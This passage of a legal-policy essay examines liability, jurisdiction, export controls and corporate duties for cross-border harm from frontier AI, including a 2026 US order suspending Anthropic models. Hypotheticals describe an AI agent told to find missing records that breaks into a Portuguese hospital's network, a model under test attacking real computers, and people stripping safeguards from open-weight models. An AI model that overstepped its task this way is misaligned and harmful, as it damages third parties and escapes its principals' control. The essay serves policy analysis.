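
The deployer, the business that puts a model to use, chooses the task and decides which systems the model can reach. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed civil liability rules whose definition of "operator" covered both "frontend" and "backend" operators (IISTL's *EU Parliament suggests civil liability regulation for artificial intelligence* (2020)). Roughly, a frontend operator controls and benefits from the system's use, and a backend operator maintains the technology behind it. Sharing liability between them may suit an accident such as a delivery robot hitting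 a cyclist, but it suits a large cross-border accident less well, because the victims would have to work out who controlled what, and the deployer might be a firm with three employees that couldn't pay for the damage.

The developer is the best party to hold liable for serious cross-border damage. It decides how to train and test the model, knows most about the risks, and is usually better able to buy insurance than its customers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm on the ground that their work is ultra-hazardous. In a summary of the bill, the institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' labs. It also complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses.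 A treaty should prevent such contracts from affecting victims' claims, and should let a developer recover from a deployer only for serious misconduct, such as ordering an attack.

Suppose a Brazilian delivery company asks an American developer's agent to find some missing records. The agent, running in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, breaks into a Portuguese hospital's network and causes €40 million of damage. If the treaty channelled liability to the developer, the hospital could claim from the developer's insurer without investigating the Brazilian company or the data centre. The same rule would have simplified claims over the 2026 break-ins, because victims would not have had to work out how much of the fault was the testing contractor's.

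If an AI model run from another country attacks a hospital's computers in Portugal, the treaty should let the hospital sue in Portugal. Nuclear claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, but that country is hard to identify when a model in one country attacks a computer in another. The convention on oil pollution has a better rule for AI, because it sends claims to the courts of the countries that suffered the damage.

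If the Brazilian company had deliberately ordered the attack, strict liability for the developer would be harder to justify. The oil convention excuses a shipowner when someone else intentionally caused all the damage, and the 1992 Fund pays instead. An AI fund could do the same, financed by developers in proportion to the computing power they use.

Suppose an anonymous group downloads a model with public weights, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a port. Nobody can find the group. Making the developer pay for all the damage users cause would probably end the release of capable open models, but exempting the developer completely would leave the port without compensation.

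A reasonable compromise would base liability on where the dangerous ability came from. If the original model could already carry out the attack once someone removed its safeguards, the developer should pay, because it should have expected people to remove them. If the group added the ability through substantial further training, the group should become the operator in law, and the fund should pay if nobody can find the group, as the 1992 Fund did for the *Gulfstream*. Investigators could test the original model for the ability, though they would sometimes disagree about the results.

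### Insurance and the case against caps

The fullest proposal that follows the nuclear pattern is Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout would make developers of frontier models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences" and require them to carry insurance. Exclusive liability would reduce litigation and insurers' total risk, so they could offer more cover at a lower price.

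The standard objection to a liability cap is that it weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a safety measure costs €30 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a €10 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents an average of €100 million of damage a year, well over its cost. But if the developer's liability is capped at €1 billion, the measure saves the developer an average of only €10 million a year, so the developer has a financial reason not to adopt it.

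Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A start-up with €1 billion has the same poor incentive even without a legal cap, and a higher cap with compulsory insurance would improve that incentive. An insurer would also have reason to inspect the developer's safety work before setting a premium. This argument is good for start-ups but weaker for Google or Meta, which could pay far more than most insurers would cover. The cap should therefore rise with a developer's assets, and a reckless developer should lose the cap, as the owner of the *Prestige* did.

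Cecil Abungu, who has written for the AI safety community about liability, doubts that strict liability would work better than liability based on fault. A fault rule directly rewards a developer for meeting a recognised standard of care, but developers write many of the standards, which is also a weakness of due diligence. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no standard yet requires.

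**Causation** would be hard to prove under either rule. Canada could identify the Soviet satellite partly from a fragment with Cyrillic writing on it, but a hospital may not know which model attacked it, or whether an AI model was involved at all. A treaty could require developers to keep logs, and could presume that their model was responsible if relevant logs were missing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which examines liability for cross-border AI harm, warns that insurers and claimants may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". A treaty limited to events such as network intrusions and physical accidents would avoid some of these disputes but leave out slower harms such as the effects of mass persuasion.

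No insurer could cover the largest risks. A fund might pay for a few billion euros of damage, and governments could add more, but no payment could make up for a catastrophe that killed millions of people or destroyed the courts and banks that handle claims. Licensing would therefore be needed alongside liability. Governments could connect the two by refusing a training permit to any developer without an insurance certificate, much as ports can turn away an uninsured tanker.

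## Jurisdiction over companies and subsidiaries abroad

A government can demand a permit or an insurance certificate only from a company over which it has legal power, or jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules for conduct, including some conduct abroad. Enforcement jurisdiction is its power to compel compliance, for example by seizing servers or arresting an engineer. In principle, this power ends at the border. The difference matters for AI because frontier developers often operate in several countries.

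### The Lotus case

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, that only French courts could try him. The judges split six to six in 1927, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

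The court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. But it left states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to people and events abroad. Turkey had arrested the officer on its own soil, and the collision had caused harm aboard a Turkish ship.

Governments later reversed the result for ship collisions by treaty. Many lawyers think the court gave states too much freedom, and in practice a state needs some real connection with the conduct it regulates. The distinction between making rules and enforcing them still holds. Brazil could pass a law on training runs that affect Brazilians, but that law would not let its inspectors enter a data centre in Texas.

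### Grounds for rules that reach abroad

A state can regulate what happens on its territory, even if the conduct only begins or ends there. It can also regulate its nationals, including its companies, wherever they act. The chemical weapons treaty, for example, requires states to punish their citizens for crimes abroad. A state can also protect its basic functions by punishing foreigners who forge its currency or steal its military secrets.

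The most disputed basis for jurisdiction is the domestic effect of foreign conduct. In 1945 an American appeals court applied US antitrust law to foreign aluminium producers that had divided production among themselves through a Swiss company, because they had intended to affect American imports and had done so. European governments objected to this approach for decades, though EU competition law now works in a similar way.

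Courts usually ask whether the effect in their country was substantial, direct and foreseeable. If any effect were enough, the developer of a popular chatbot would have to obey the rules of every country where people can use it. Portugal would have a good claim to jurisdiction over the developer of a model that broke into a hospital's network in Lisbon, but probably not over the developer of a chatbot that gave a Portuguese student a bad answer.

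### Barcelona Traction and the separate subsidiary

A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The leading case concerns Barcelona Traction, a company incorporated in Toronto in 1911 that supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders, most of whom it said were Belgian. In 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1, because the right to claim for harm to the company belonged to Canada.

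The ruling was about which government may bring a claim, but states have also relied on it in disputes about which government may regulate. A subsidiary is legally a separate company with its own nationality. DeepMind's British company, for instance, remains British even though it belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. The United States can give orders to Alphabet because Alphabet is American, but it would need some other ground to give orders directly to the British company.

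This separation protects the host country's right to govern its own companies. It also helps corporate groups to look for the weakest rules.

The simplest response is to regulate the parent company. Since 2012 American law has barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from most trade with Iran, and if a subsidiary breaks the ban, the parent pays the penalty. An AI statute could likewise bar foreign subsidiaries from training models without a permit and penalize the parent for violations. American officials would not have to act abroad, since the parent controls the subsidiary's directors, its budget and usually the model weights.

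### The Anti-Bribery Convention

Governments agreed to regulate their companies' conduct abroad when they signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. The United States had banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977. The companies complained that competitors in Europe could still pay bribes and, in some countries, deduct them from their taxable income. American officials therefore pressed other exporting countries to adopt the same rule. A government that regulates its AI developers first would have a similar reason to want a treaty.

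Each party to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention must make foreign bribery a crime, hold companies liable for it, and claim jurisdiction when any part of the offence takes place on its territory. A party that prosecutes its nationals for other crimes committed abroad must do the same for bribery. Article 5 bars prosecutors from considering national economic interests or relations with another state. The convention does not mention subsidiaries. The OECD later recommended that countries stop companies from escaping liability by acting through related companies, but a parent company's liability still depends on domestic law.

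The treaty has produced some very large cases. In 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities over bribes in many countries. The United States had jurisdiction partly because Siemens had listed its shares in New York.

But enforcement has been poor overall. Two decades after the Convention took effect, close to half of its parties had not punished anyone for foreign bribery. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers. Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE over its Saudi contracts in 2006, citing national security, after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law, and his administration resumed it four months later with narrower priorities.

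The OECD's working group reviews each country and publishes its criticisms, but it cannot prosecute a company whose home state prefers not to. An AI treaty would have the same weakness, and more severely, because frontier developers are concentrated in two main home states. If one of those states stopped enforcing the treaty, a large share of frontier developers would face no pressure at home.

### Article 2 of the EU AI Act

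A state without a frontier developer can still set conditions for access to its market. Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers foreign providers and deployers when people use their system's output in the EU. If a New York recruiter runs candidates through a model on American servers and sends the ranking to an employer in Paris, the Act can apply even though nobody sold the system in Europe.

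The EU's AI Act requires any provider that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the Act's preamble applies this duty wherever the model was trained. Foreign providers of such models must usually appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. Fines for these providers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market.

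All these powers operate inside the EU, so a company with customers and bank accounts there has good reason to comply. A company that leaves loses its European revenue but can probably ignore the fine.

The more important gap is in what the Act covers. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Schwab and colleagues found similar exclusions across the jurisdictions they studied, and noted that governments often do not publish their rules for these fields. A developer that uses its most capable model only inside its American offices places nothing on the EU market. And if a model being tested broke into a Portuguese hospital's computers, it would be hard to argue that the intrusion was an output used by someone in the EU.

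### Export rules that follow American chips

American export rules apply to the product itself and can still apply after it has been resold several times. A Malaysian company that resells an Nvidia chip may need a licence from Washington even if no American takes part in the sale. The rules can also cover chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, foundries then needed a licence from the bureau to send them chips.

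The rules also take account of who owns a subsidiary, even though it is a separate legal entity. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says this resolved an ambiguity left by the rollback of the Biden administration's chip rules. According to Quartz (2026), it had been unclear whether Chinese AI companies operating in places like Malaysia could buy the chips there.

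A Chinese developer could still rent the chips from someone else. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. BIS (2026) said in its press release that companies should not be able to avoid the limits on shipping chips by using data centres in third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Operators cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among linked data centres.

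Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and rents 2,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer. No party to the contract is American, and nothing happens in the United States. The United States still claims jurisdiction because the chips are American-designed and might help a rival's security services. If the data centre was already serving this customer before the rule, its owner has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Malaysia might object to an American agency choosing its companies' customers, but the owner will probably comply because the next generation of chips also comes from American designers.

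American export controls are a weak tool for a treaty because one government can change them quickly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. In November, BIS tightened the rules on renting and removed the Biden-era export classification for model weights. States that relied on American controls to enforce an AI agreement would want the United States to promise not to relax them unilaterally.

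### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the American government issued an order under export law against an AI model instead of a chip. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It shared an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected users because of its hacking ability. The government's voluntary review of unreleased models, which could last up to a month, had begun ten days before the order, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

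The two sides disagree about what went wrong. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, got round Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and says that other public models could find the same flaws.

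The letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as quoted in the Miami Herald. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably separate its users by nationality in that time, so by midnight it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

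The government retreated in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its newest models only to a small group of partners.

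On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

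### Was access to the model an export?

Anthropic is an American company based in San Francisco, so the United States could easily establish jurisdiction under international law, but its authority under American law was less clear. When a user in Toronto asks Claude a question, the answer crosses the border but the weights stay on the company's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS did not yet have that power.

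The government could reply that a rival can send a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this makes access an export. Export rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States leave out compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also notes that one rule the letter cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner.

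Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, which is that some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, could themselves be controlled technology. But the letter named the models, not particular answers. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the order a week later.

The November chip rule avoids much of this difficulty because it mainly requires a licence for moving or repurposing the chips, not for using them remotely. A treaty that relied on home states to suspend dangerous models would need a clearer statute than the one Commerce used. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts.

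### Power at home and exposure abroad

The episode shows that a willing home state can stop a hosted model almost at once. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is a good objection for models with public weights, but it is less convincing for Fable 5, because every user depended on servers that Anthropic controlled. If a treaty required states to suspend a model after a serious incident, the United States could do so within hours.

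Precision was a bigger problem than speed. An order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans, and one aimed at hostile intelligence services cut off allies. Developers could build better identity checks, but these would probably miss an intelligence officer with a false passport while inconveniencing a French student.

Other governments could do little. The EU could have ordered Anthropic to keep serving European customers, but the company would have faced prosecution in the United States if it had complied. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". At the G7 summit five days after the American order, President Macron of France welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He promised more money for French AI.

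For those governments, a treaty could be worth having even if it did not restrain developers. The United States might promise to warn its partners before suspending a model, to explain the danger to their security agencies, and to keep hospitals and other essential users connected where it safely could. In return, its partners could agree to suspend the same model on servers in their own countries. The United States would give up some freedom of action in exchange for help suspending copies it could not reach itself.

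### The Soviet pipeline and blocking laws

States sometimes order their companies to disobey another state's rules. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its ban on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The administration was responding to martial law in Poland and was targeting a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe that the European governments wanted.

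France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors despite the American ban, and Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid several companies from complying with it. The European Community protested that the ban broke international law and cited *Barcelona Traction* on the nationality of companies. A Dutch court ordered a subsidiary of another American group to deliver equipment it had sold for use in the Soviet Union, because the subsidiary was a Dutch company. The United States punished Dresser France by cutting off its access to American goods and technology, but lifted the ban in November.

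The EU adopted a general blocking statute in 1996. It forbids European companies from complying with listed American laws, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and lets them sue to recover resulting losses. Its record is discouraging. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project anyway, because it depended on American banks and investors. A blocking statute can subject a company to conflicting laws without changing which government's penalties it fears more.

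China has a broader set of countermeasures. Rules from January 2021 let its Commerce Ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and a law passed that June allows sanctions on people and organisations that help carry out foreign measures against China. In October 2025 China also copied the American method by claiming control over some foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths. It suspended that rule the following month, initially for a year, as part of a trade truce.

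A cloud company in Singapore could face an American order to drop a Chinese customer and a Chinese penalty for doing so. States could reduce such conflicts by naming one state as lead supervisor for each model, much as launching states do for a satellite, if the others had to accept its orders. Under the Anti-Bribery Convention, when several parties have jurisdiction, they only have to consult each other, which would be too slow if a model were already attacking computers.

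### Companies that move

A developer can also try to change its home state. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its staff in China. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for $2 billion or more. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. China still claimed a say over technology developed in China, even though the company was formally based in Singapore and the buyer was American.

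Manus was also easier to move than a frontier developer would be, because it had built its product on other companies' models. OpenAI or Google would have to move thousands of staff and find a country with enough electricity and chips. American export rules would still apply to the chips, and might well apply to the weights too. It is a more realistic threat that a small developer would relocate, or that a large one would move only its riskiest experiments. A treaty should therefore keep a developer's former home state responsible for work that began there, at least until another member state has taken over supervising that work.

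### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes to make relocation less attractive by assessing whole countries rather than individual companies. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states that had adopted and could enforce them. Domestic regulators would still oversee the companies, so foreign inspectors would not need access to a frontier developer's secrets. A small state without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

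To qualify, a country might have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers. The proposed threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, which many models now exceed, but regulators would be expected to adjust it.

Certified states would use trade to put pressure on uncertified countries. They would refuse products with AI from those countries anywhere in their supply chain, and would not export advanced chips to them. Belfield's later plan uses a similar chip restriction. The organisation could also make these trade bans a condition of certification. Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a rule-breaker, and each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this scheme punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to make an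 effort to avoid imposing it.

The model is civil aviation, where a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how well countries supervise their airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. This gives governments whose airlines want to fly there a strong reason to improve their supervision, and nobody has to inspect every foreign airline.

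AI products are much harder to stop at a border than aircraft. A German car might contain software that an engineer wrote with help from an uncertified model, and neither the engineer nor a customs officer could easily prove where the help came from. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control. A ban on selling or hosting uncertified models would be easier to enforce than a ban on everything made with their help, but it would put less pressure on the country it targets.

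Judging whole countries can also be unfair to careful companies. The United States once banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way it worked, partly because it shut out shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boats had used turtle-safe nets. The judges accepted a more flexible version in 2001. An AI scheme could likewise admit a developer from an uncertified country if it passed a direct inspection, but that country's government would then have less reason to join the treaty.

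Trager and colleagues see further risks in their own plan. The major powers share less of an interest in AI than in aviation safety, and some might use the organisation to learn about their rivals' technology. If the trade bans were compulsory and one large market left, other members might follow. The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services.

The hardest case is one in which the United States is not certified. Members would have to give up most of the leading models, and several had just complained loudly about losing two of them for 18 days. They could start with a milder penalty, like the one Mexico faced when the American aviation regulator downgraded its rating in 2021. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. Members of an AI scheme could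 similarly keep the American models they already used and refuse only new ones. They would lose little at first, but more with each new generation of models.

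## Attempts to place international obligations on companies themselves

A certification scheme still works through governments, so a developer whose home state does not join can avoid much of it. A treaty that placed duties on the company itself would apply wherever it trained its models, even if its home state had no AI law. Governments and campaigners have tried to create such duties since the 1970s, mainly to protect human rights.

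### Can international law bind a company?

Supporters of direct duties argue first that states can create duties for whomever they choose. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of crimes under international law, whatever German law had allowed. Opponents quote the tribunal's statement that "men, not … abstract entities" commit such crimes. But the judges were answering defendants who said that only the German state could be responsible, and no company was on trial. In 1948 an American military court at Nuremberg found that the chemical company IG Farben had itself plundered property in occupied countries, although the court could convict only the company's managers.

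States can give companies duties under international law without giving them rights or a say in making the rules, just as individuals can be guilty of war crimes without having a vote on the laws of war. This answers a different objection, that legal status would make companies more powerful because they might demand such a say.

Supporters also claim that some treaties already bind companies. The Law of the Sea Convention forbids any "natural or juridical person" to appropriate the deep seabed, and the oil-spill convention makes the shipowner liable for pollution. Sceptics reply that a British court orders a shipowner to pay because a British statute requires it. If Parliament repealed the statute, the owner might in theory still owe the money under the treaty, but a fisherman harmed by the spill would have no court in which to claim it. The sceptics seem right about most treaties, though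 contracts with the International Seabed Authority are an exception because international judges can rule on them.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for placing international obligations directly on companies. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and the International Criminal Court tries only individuals. France proposed in 1998 that the criminal court should also try companies, but withdrew the idea, partly because many countries did not hold companies criminally liable under their own law. Supporters answer that states have many duties that no court can enforce. But a state that breaks a treaty risks retaliation by other states, whereas a government needs domestic law to fine a company, seize its property or shut it out of a market. A direct obligation is therefore useful mainly where a domestic court will apply it or the company has agreed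 to arbitration.

### The 2003 Norms and the 2011 Guiding Principles

In August 2003 a group of UN experts, the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, approved draft Norms for companies. The Norms would have obliged companies to respect, protect and help fulfil human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence". The UN would have monitored the companies, and they would have owed reparation to victims.

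Business groups objected, with some justification, that the Norms gave companies the work of governments. Under the Norms, a developer that supplied software to most of a small country's schools might have had to help fulfil children's right to education, and the education minister could then have blamed the developer for bad schools. In April 2004 the governments on the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that they had not asked for the Norms and that the document had "no legal standing".

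The following year the Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to recommend what to do next. Ruggie thought the drafters were wrong to claim that they were restating existing law, because international law placed few such duties on companies. He also thought "influence" was a poor basis for dividing responsibilities between companies and governments.

Ruggie's alternative was the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed without a vote in June 2011. Human rights treaties legally require states to protect people from abuse by companies. The Principles distinguish this duty from a company's responsibility to respect human rights, which is an expectation of society. That responsibility applies even where the local government is corrupt or indifferent, but a company that ignores it has not broken international law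 for that reason alone.

Under the Principles, a developer that wants to sell a model to a police force should first assess whether the model could lead to wrongful arrests. It should then change the product or the contract if necessary, check how officers use the model, publish what it finds, and help compensate people harmed by its mistakes. If the developer did none of this, a person wrongly arrested could complain publicly but could not sue under the Principles.

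Some governments have since turned parts of the Principles into law. France has required its largest companies to plan for human rights risks in their supply chains since 2017, and the EU adopted a similar directive in 2024. But domestic law can be weakened. NOVA BHRE's *A Binding Treaty on Business and Human Rights*, an overview from a Portuguese university centre, refers to the directive's "recent demise" and argues that this makes a UN treaty more important.

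### The treaty under negotiation since 2014

The Human Rights Council began work on that treaty in June 2014, on a proposal from Ecuador and South Africa. The vote was 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions. The United States and the EU members on the Council voted against, and China voted in favour.

In 2017 the Ecuadorian chair issued a paper of proposed elements that listed obligations for companies as well as states. The first full draft, in 2018, put the main duties on states, which would have to require companies by law to look for human rights risks, make them liable for abuses and give victims access to courts. Four more drafts had followed by 2023, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *UN binding treaty*, and they kept this basic approach.

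One reason for the change was that a direct duty would have needed a court or monitoring body with power over companies, which governments had not agreed to create. Governments also already knew how to write treaties that required them to legislate. Politics probably mattered too, because the EU wanted a text close to the Guiding Principles, and without the EU the treaty would not have bound the home states of many multinationals.

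Campaigners object that victims would still depend on governments that have often failed to protect them. If a mining company poisons a villager's river, the villager gains little from a treaty when the local courts are afraid of the company. The draft tries to address this by letting victims sue in other countries, including the company's home state. Domestic courts, unlike a UN committee, can also seize a company's bank account.

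Progress has been slow. *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a summary by the Catholic charity network CIDSE, reports that 63 states attended the October 2025 session. Only 35 attended a consultation on definitions and the preamble in May 2026, and their comments showed they were still divided, according to Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations*. ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2026) reports that the chair told that meeting a revised draft would follow in 2027.

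The twelfth and latest session took place in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026. Beforehand, CIDSE (2026) urged negotiators to put substance before speed and called the EU's engagement crucial. During the talks, Friends of the Earth International complained in *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears* that corporate lobbyists were taking part as "non-governmental organisations". Huruy (2026) reported in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales* that the idea of an international tribunal for multinationals also came up. The session ended without a finished treaty, and the campaigners behind the tribunal are preparing for another stage of negotiations, according to Rusca (2026) in *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales*.

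Even a finished treaty would cover only part of what worries governments about frontier AI. If a model stole patients' records, that could count as an abuse of the right to privacy. Stealing a security company's trade secrets probably could not be treated as a human rights abuse, and a dangerous training run that had not yet hurt anyone would be even harder to describe as one.

### Companies in international criminal courts

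One international court, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, has convicted a company. The UN and Lebanon set it up to try those accused of killing the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in 2005. After two Lebanese news organisations published information about people they presented as confidential witnesses, the tribunal charged the journalists and the companies they worked for with contempt.

The tribunal's rules allowed it to punish any "person" who knowingly interfered with its work. The contempt judge read this to mean only human beings. In October 2014 an appeals panel disagreed, partly because Lebanese law already recognised corporate crime and partly because a court needs to protect its witnesses from companies too. The broadcaster was acquitted. In 2016 the judge convicted the newspaper's owner, Akhbar Beirut, and fined it €6,000.

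This is a limited precedent for AI, because the case concerned a court's power to protect its own proceedings, and the tribunal could not have tried a company for the murder itself. But it shows that judges can work out what a company "knew" and "intended" by looking at the people who run it.

The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 goes much further but is not in force. It would give a new African court power to try companies for 14 crimes, including war crimes, corruption and dumping hazardous waste. Prosecutors could prove a company's intention by showing that the criminal act was company policy. They could prove its knowledge even if the relevant information was divided among its employees.

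The rule on knowledge would apply well to AI developers. One engineer may know that a test network is connected to the internet, while another knows that the model has started attacking a real address. Neither engineer knows enough to be guilty, but the company does, because the rule combines what its employees know. However, none of the 14 crimes is aimed at AI or computer intrusion, and the protocol needs 15 ratifications. Angola appears to be the only country that has ratified it. The cost of a new court may deter some governments, and human rights groups dislike a clause that protects serving heads of state from prosecution.

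### The Alien Tort Statute, from Kiobel to Cisco

For about forty years, the most promising place to sue a company under international law was an American court. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong that violates an American treaty or international law, which the statute calls "the law of nations". Lawyers rarely used it until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a suit over torture in Paraguay. Other victims then began to sue companies under the statute.

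In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court left room for a few new kinds of claim if the international rule was clear and widely accepted. It then rejected one case after another:

- In *Kiobel* (2013), Nigerians accused Shell of helping their government to attack people who protested against oil production. The Court held that the statute did not cover wrongs committed abroad. An appeals court had earlier ruled that customary international law does not bind companies at all, but the justices did not decide that question.
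- In *Jesner* (2018), victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories sued Arab Bank, a Jordanian company, for financing the attackers. By five votes to four, the Court refused to allow claims against foreign companies.
- In *Nestlé* (2021), former child slaves on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast sued American companies that bought the cocoa. The Court held that general business decisions made in the United States were not a strong enough connection.

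In the latest case, members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes, accused the technology company Cisco of developing surveillance tools that helped the Chinese authorities find and arrest them. The US Supreme Court rejected their claims in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on 23 June 2026. Six justices held that courts may not create any new right to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. They reasoned that such cases interfere with foreign policy, and that only Congress should decide whether private people can sue over violations of international law.

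The majority did not change the law on three wrongs that lawyers recognised in 1789: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct. A separate 1991 law lets victims sue a person who "subjects" them to torture, but the Court held that it does not cover those who only help with the torture. The Court had already decided in 2012 that only human beings can be sued under this law.

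The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco and Cimex* says the ruling effectively overruled *Sosa*. The majority thought nobody would lose much, because the Supreme Court had never approved a new claim. But it acknowledged in a footnote that many plaintiffs had obtained large settlements, which they could do only while companies feared losing. CACI, a military contractor, soon relied on the decision in a July brief asking an appeals court to throw out a judgment against it over the abuse of detainees in Iraq (CACI, 2026).

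The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* criticises the Court for closing federal courts to such claims even though Congress and the State Department have both condemned the persecution. The majority's best answer is that Congress can create a right to sue whenever it wants.

Under *Cisco*, if the United States joined an AI treaty, a Portuguese hospital could not use the Alien Tort Statute to sue an American developer for breaking it. Congress would have to create a right to sue in the implementing law. The hospital could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but that claim would have to rest on American tort law, not the treaty's standards. *Cisco* did not decide whether international law binds companies.

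### Nevsun in Canada

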